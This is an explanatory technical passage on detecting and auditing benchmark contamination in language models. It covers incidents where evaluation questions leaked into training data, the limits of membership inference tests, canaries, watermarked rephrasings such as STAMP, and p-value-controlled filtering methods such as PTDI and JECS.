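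A similar error affected the German–English model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The creators of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, publish all its questions in a single file with the default label "train". The model's data pipeline selected files by label, so it processed the evaluation questions as training material, and paraphrases of them ended up in the training data in both languages. Members of the public noticed soon after the release because the developers had published the dataset. The developers confirmed the error and named three other benchmarks affected by the same rule.

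According to *Olmo 3*, Ai2 developed a new method for decontaminating that model's mid-training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found ZebraLogic's test items in data from a later stage. They could find them only because that data was public. *MeditronFO* (2026), a medical training pipeline, makes such checks easier by listing how many rows its filter removed from each training set for each benchmark and logging every removed sample with the question it matched.

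Outsiders have much less to examine when a model is closed. *swe bench*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check on SWE-bench, a benchmark of fixes to open-source software. A Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that the model had memorised each fix it wrote. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not. This check avoids some problems of membership scores because it looks for details that skill alone would not explain. However, the estimates depend on the judgement of another model from the same developer.

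The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed a later Anthropic system card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found more information about contamination than in the OpenAI and Google cards it had reviewed. It also noted that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods or settings that are not available through public interfaces. Outsiders cannot repeat the training data search behind a developer's contamination report.

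## What a positive result proves, and benchmarks built to be audited

A developer can find out whether its model trained on a benchmark by searching the training data, but an accuser usually has only a test result. How much the result proves depends on how often the same test would flag a model that had not trained on the benchmark. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model.

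### The comparison nobody can make

They imagine a developer who has collected a dataset containing a text x and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it, which leads to this definition:

false positive rate = share of models trained on the same data without x that the test would flag

An auditor could measure this by repeating the training run many times without x, but for a commercial model that is as impractical as running LiRA.

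The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts the model cannot have seen and count how many it flags. This varies the text and keeps the model fixed, while the definition does the opposite. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose models trained without x have a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, by chance. On every other unseen text the loss is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its estimated false positive rate is zero, but its true rate for x is 50%.

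Maini and colleagues' proposal to use an author's unpublished drafts as the reference set has a different weakness. The test can flag a model that never trained on the published work, even if the author chose at random which version to publish. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a copy with the other name, because encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites are full of Harry Potter.

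### A reference set chosen at random

These objections are weaker for a benchmark whose creators withheld a random half. In the earlier example, the creators published a random 2,000 of 4,000 questions. If publication had no effect on the model, it would have been the same whichever 2,000 they published. The auditor can therefore shuffle the labels "published" and "private", rerun the whole analysis, and see how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If five of 999 shuffles do, the p-value is 6/1,000.

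The auditor knows exactly how the creators made their draw, so this p-value is valid without retraining. Odd behavior by the model on a few questions doesn't invalidate it, since those questions were equally likely to end up in the private half. Zhang and colleagues accept that held-out data can work if the creators choose it suitably, so their claim that the false positive rate is unknowable doesn't apply to this design.

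Their point about publication still applies. People discuss published questions on forums, post solutions and write variants. A model trained on those pages, but never on the benchmark file, could do better on the public half. A low p-value is therefore evidence that publishing the questions affected the model, which is a weaker claim than saying the developer trained on the file. The distinction could decide a copyright case. It matters less for a benchmark score, because close variants of the questions count as contamination too. But publication can also affect the final model without any training on the questions, if the developer chooses between versions of the model by their scores on the public half.

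Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim recitation as proof. Their rough bound on the false positive rate is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If an auditor tries 100 prompts and a million continuations are about equally plausible, a model that wasn't trained on the text has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the right one. The bound is useless when the text is predictable, as when a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". Reciting the full wording of a story problem is therefore strong evidence of training on it, unlike giving its one-word answer.

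### Mistaking a neighbour for a member

A valid test of the whole set doesn't show which questions the model trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, examined verdicts on single training examples for image classifiers. They took the images that an attack most confidently labelled as members, then searched another public dataset for the most similar images of the same class.

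For one classifier, an attack flagged only 0.003% of ordinary non-members but roughly 5% of these near neighbours, about 1,800 times the rate. LiRA's false positive rate rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such attacks can identify a kind of image the model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which image of that kind was in the training data. They compare this to DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population.

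This experiment took its neighbours from around the most suspicious images, so the figures describe a bad case. The evidence for language models is mixed. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in member texts, the altered versions looked less familiar than ordinary unseen texts. But leaked GSM8K questions raised accuracy on paraphrases as well. If a test question closely resembles one in the published training split, an auditor should be wary of treating a high membership score as evidence that the test question leaked.

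### Random strings

The creators of a new benchmark can build in a random comparison by adding a canary, a meaningless string drawn at random before release. An auditor later checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published string than to strings the creators could have drawn instead.

Suppose the canary is a random nine-digit number. The auditor computes the model's loss on it and on 999 unused numbers, each placed at the same point in the file. If two unused numbers have a lower loss, the published one ranks third of 1,000 and the p-value is 0.003. By the same reasoning as in the order test, the creators had only a 3 in 1,000 chance of drawing one of a clean model's top three numbers. In general:

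false positive rate ≤ k / N, if the test flags a canary that ranks among the top k of N strings

The bound holds for any model. Using a meaningless number also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because people have no reason to discuss or quote one.

A single string that occurs once in a large corpus will probably leave too weak a trace to detect. The benchmark's creators could instead attach a separate canary to each question and pool the results. Suppose they toss a coin to choose which of two strings to publish with each of 1,000 questions, and the model assigns the higher probability to the published string in 540 cases. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark would do so in about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the p-value is about 0.006.

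Canaries are also easy to remove. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of random strings and of characters replaced by look-alikes. A developer who strips out the canaries and trains on the questions would pass the test, whether the removal was deliberate or part of routine cleaning.

LexiMark hides a mark in ordinary prose by replacing the least predictable words with even less predictable synonyms, for example "quick" with "speedy". On models trained further on the marked text, German and colleagues needed six records to reach a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 without the substitutions. The substitutions make members easier to detect, but because the method chooses words for their unpredictability rather than at random, they do not by themselves give the test a known false positive rate.

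### Watermarked rephrasings

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, combine a hidden mark with a random choice. The mark is a text watermark. At each step of writing, a secret key and the preceding words determine which words in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the watermark nudges the language model towards the green ones.

1. A language model, here the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, rephrases every question several times, using a different key for each version.
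2. The creators publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private.
3. For each question, the auditor subtracts the suspect model's average perplexity on the private versions from its perplexity on the public one.
4. A paired t-test checks whether these differences are below zero on average.

The same language model writes both sides of the comparison, unlike in PaCoST. A bag-of-words classifier distinguished originals from rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five datasets, but did no better than chance at telling apart rephrasings made with different keys.

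Rastogi and colleagues continued training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four rephrased benchmarks. The table gives the p-values.

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| STAMP without watermarks | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| PaCoST | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
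| Dataset inference with other unseen questions | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Detecting a single copy is impressive, since the order test missed all three sets that occurred once. About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001. But the contaminated text was in the last data the model trained on, and OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is nearly 600 times as large as the one in this experiment. The signal weakened as the corpus grew, although it changed little between 4 and 6 billion tokens.

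The t-test treats each question as independent evidence, but in these experiments one randomly chosen key determined the public version of a whole benchmark. If a clean model happened to assign higher probability to that key's word choices across many questions, the test could give a false positive. Rastogi and colleagues checked for this by rephrasing other questions from the same benchmarks with the same public keys. The contaminated model's p-values on these were between 0.15 and 0.56, so there were no false positives. Creators can avoid the problem by choosing the public version separately for each question, which the method allows.

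STAMP also partly answers the objection about publication. If people discuss a question in their own words, their text makes every version of it, public or private, more familiar to the model. Only text that copies the public wording makes the public version more familiar than the private ones. For the same reason, the test would tend to miss training on looser paraphrases.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of watermark but without private versions. The auditor gives the suspect model the published questions and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that was not trained on the questions has no information about the key, so about half of these predictions should be green. A model that has memorised the questions will predict green tokens more often. In one experiment,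 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. That is about 1,400 more than expected by chance, an excess of 13 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

To compare detection with the effect on scores, Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, with up to 16 copies of three benchmarks. Each cell gives the p-value and the gain in accuracy.

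| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001, +4.3 points | 0.06, +3.1 points | 0.000002, +5.1 points |
| 8 | 0.000003, +9.5 points | 0.00003, +9.9 points | Below 10⁻¹², +10.2 points |
| 16 | Below 10⁻¹², +18.2 points | Below 10⁻¹², +24.9 points | Below 10⁻¹², +23.5 points |

On these benchmarks, the test clearly detected every leak that raised accuracy by more than about four points. The p-value does not measure the probability that the model is uncontaminated, although the paper describes it as an upper bound on that probability.

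Rephrasing a benchmark somewhat changes what it measures. STAMP preserved the ranking of five models on all four benchmarks, but individual scores moved by up to about three points. Llama 3 8B went from 51.8% to 54.9% on GSM8K. A shift of that size could change the ranking of models whose scores are closer together. Look-alike characters changed scores far more. They reduced Mistral 7B's score on TriviaQA from 67.2% to 46.0%, while the STAMP version reduced it only to 65.9%.

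Sander and colleagues found that some questions stopped making sense when an 8-billion-parameter model rephrased them, especially in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. A 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these errors. Their test also works best when the suspect model divides text into the same tokens as the rephrasing model. A developer could evade it by rewording the questions again, or by training only on the answers.

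### Withholding part of the benchmark

Randomly withholding part of a benchmark leaves the wording of the questions unchanged and lets the auditor compare accuracy directly. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 public questions correctly and 74% of 1,000 private ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 10 percentage points. This difference estimates how much publication raised the model's accuracy, which no membership score can do, and calculating it requires only the model's answers. It misses any gain that carries over to the private questions, such as the gain from training on many problems of the same type.

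Membership tests that use a withheld part of a benchmark are valid but can lack statistical power. In the STAMP experiment, dataset inference with other unseen questions as the reference set detected training on only two of the four benchmarks.

The private questions may also be useless for later audits once the auditor has sent them to a closed model's provider. To guard against this, the creators can use each question for only one audit. Dividing 2,000 private questions into four batches of 500 allows four audits, but each is less sensitive. Comparing 2,000 public questions with 500 private ones is about as precise as comparing 800 with 800, so the smallest detectable shift is about 60% larger than with all 2,000 private questions. Canaries are easier to replace, because the auditor can draw new unused strings for every audit.

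All these designs have to be in place before a benchmark is released. Nobody can now choose at random which MMLU questions to publish, and a watermarked new edition could reveal only whether a model trained on that edition. Rastogi and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of statistical tests, because a valid test requires knowing how the creators produced the data.

### Filtering with a controlled error rate

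With a benchmark that is already public, an auditor can try to identify the contaminated questions and score models on the rest. A simple threshold on a membership score gives no indication of how many of the flagged questions are errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, a paper presented at a 2026 conference, aim to control that share. Their method, PTDI, starts by comparing each question's score with those of n texts that the model is known not to have seen:

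p = (1 + number of unseen texts that look at least as familiar) / (n + 1)

PTDI then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of flagged questions that are errors. Suppose the auditor has 200 questions, and 20 have p-values of 0.01 or less. If all 200 were clean, about two would have p-values that low by chance, so flagging the 20 should produce at most about two errors, or 10%. PTDI also estimates how many of the questions are clean and adjusts the p-values accordingly, which lets it flag more questions at the same error rate.

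On WikiMIA with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, PTDI's actual error rate was 4.9% for a target of 5%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method with the same target. But PTDI can miss nearly all the members when the target is strict. At a target of 10%, it found only 1.7% to 5.9% of members on one model, depending on the score. These results also come from a dataset where old and new articles are easy to tell apart, so PTDI would probably find even fewer members on matched text.

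The guarantee requires the known unseen texts to resemble the unseen questions in the suspect set. It also holds only for large samples, and it applies to the average error rate, not to any single audit. Liu and colleagues suggest news articles written after the model's training as one source of unseen texts. Using such articles to audit a benchmark would repeat the mistake behind WikiMIA, and the true error rate could be far above the target.

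Filtering separately for each model would also give each one a different benchmark. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, May 2026) proposed JECS, which selects one set of questions for several models. JECS reverses the comparison by using texts that every model is known to have trained on, and keeps a question only if it looks unfamiliar beside them. Each question gets one p-value per model, and JECS takes the largest, so a question has to appear unseen by every model. This rule alone discards too many clean questions, so JECS rescales the p-values before applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

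Combining separate filters does not work as well as JECS. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10% contaminated questions, JECS left 4% contaminated. Keeping any question that passed at least one filter left 76%, the same as no filtering, and keeping only those that passed all four left 37%. Each filter wrongly keeps a few questions. These errors add up across the models, while few questions are clean for all four.

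In tests on 16 fine-tuned versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, JECS kept 45% of the clean research-paper excerpts at the 10% target, compared with 9% for the rule without rescaling. On WikiMIA, with the same model and score, it kept 0.3%. The models had trained on their member texts three times, so accidental contamination would probably be harder to separate from clean text. A filter that discards most clean questions can also change the benchmark's difficulty, because the most predictable questions are the most likely to be mistaken for training data.

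JECS needs known members that resemble the contaminated questions, and its proof assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the largest p-values. Liu and colleagues suggest taking the known members from published training splits and other disclosed sources. They expect the training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act to help, though a summary of sources can't be used to confirm that a particular question was in the data. Training splits are also risky because a developer may have used them many times, while a leaked test question may have occurred once. The leaked question would then look unfamiliar next to the known members, and JECS could keep it as clean. The guarantee covers only exact copies, so a question the model saw only in paraphrase counts as clean.
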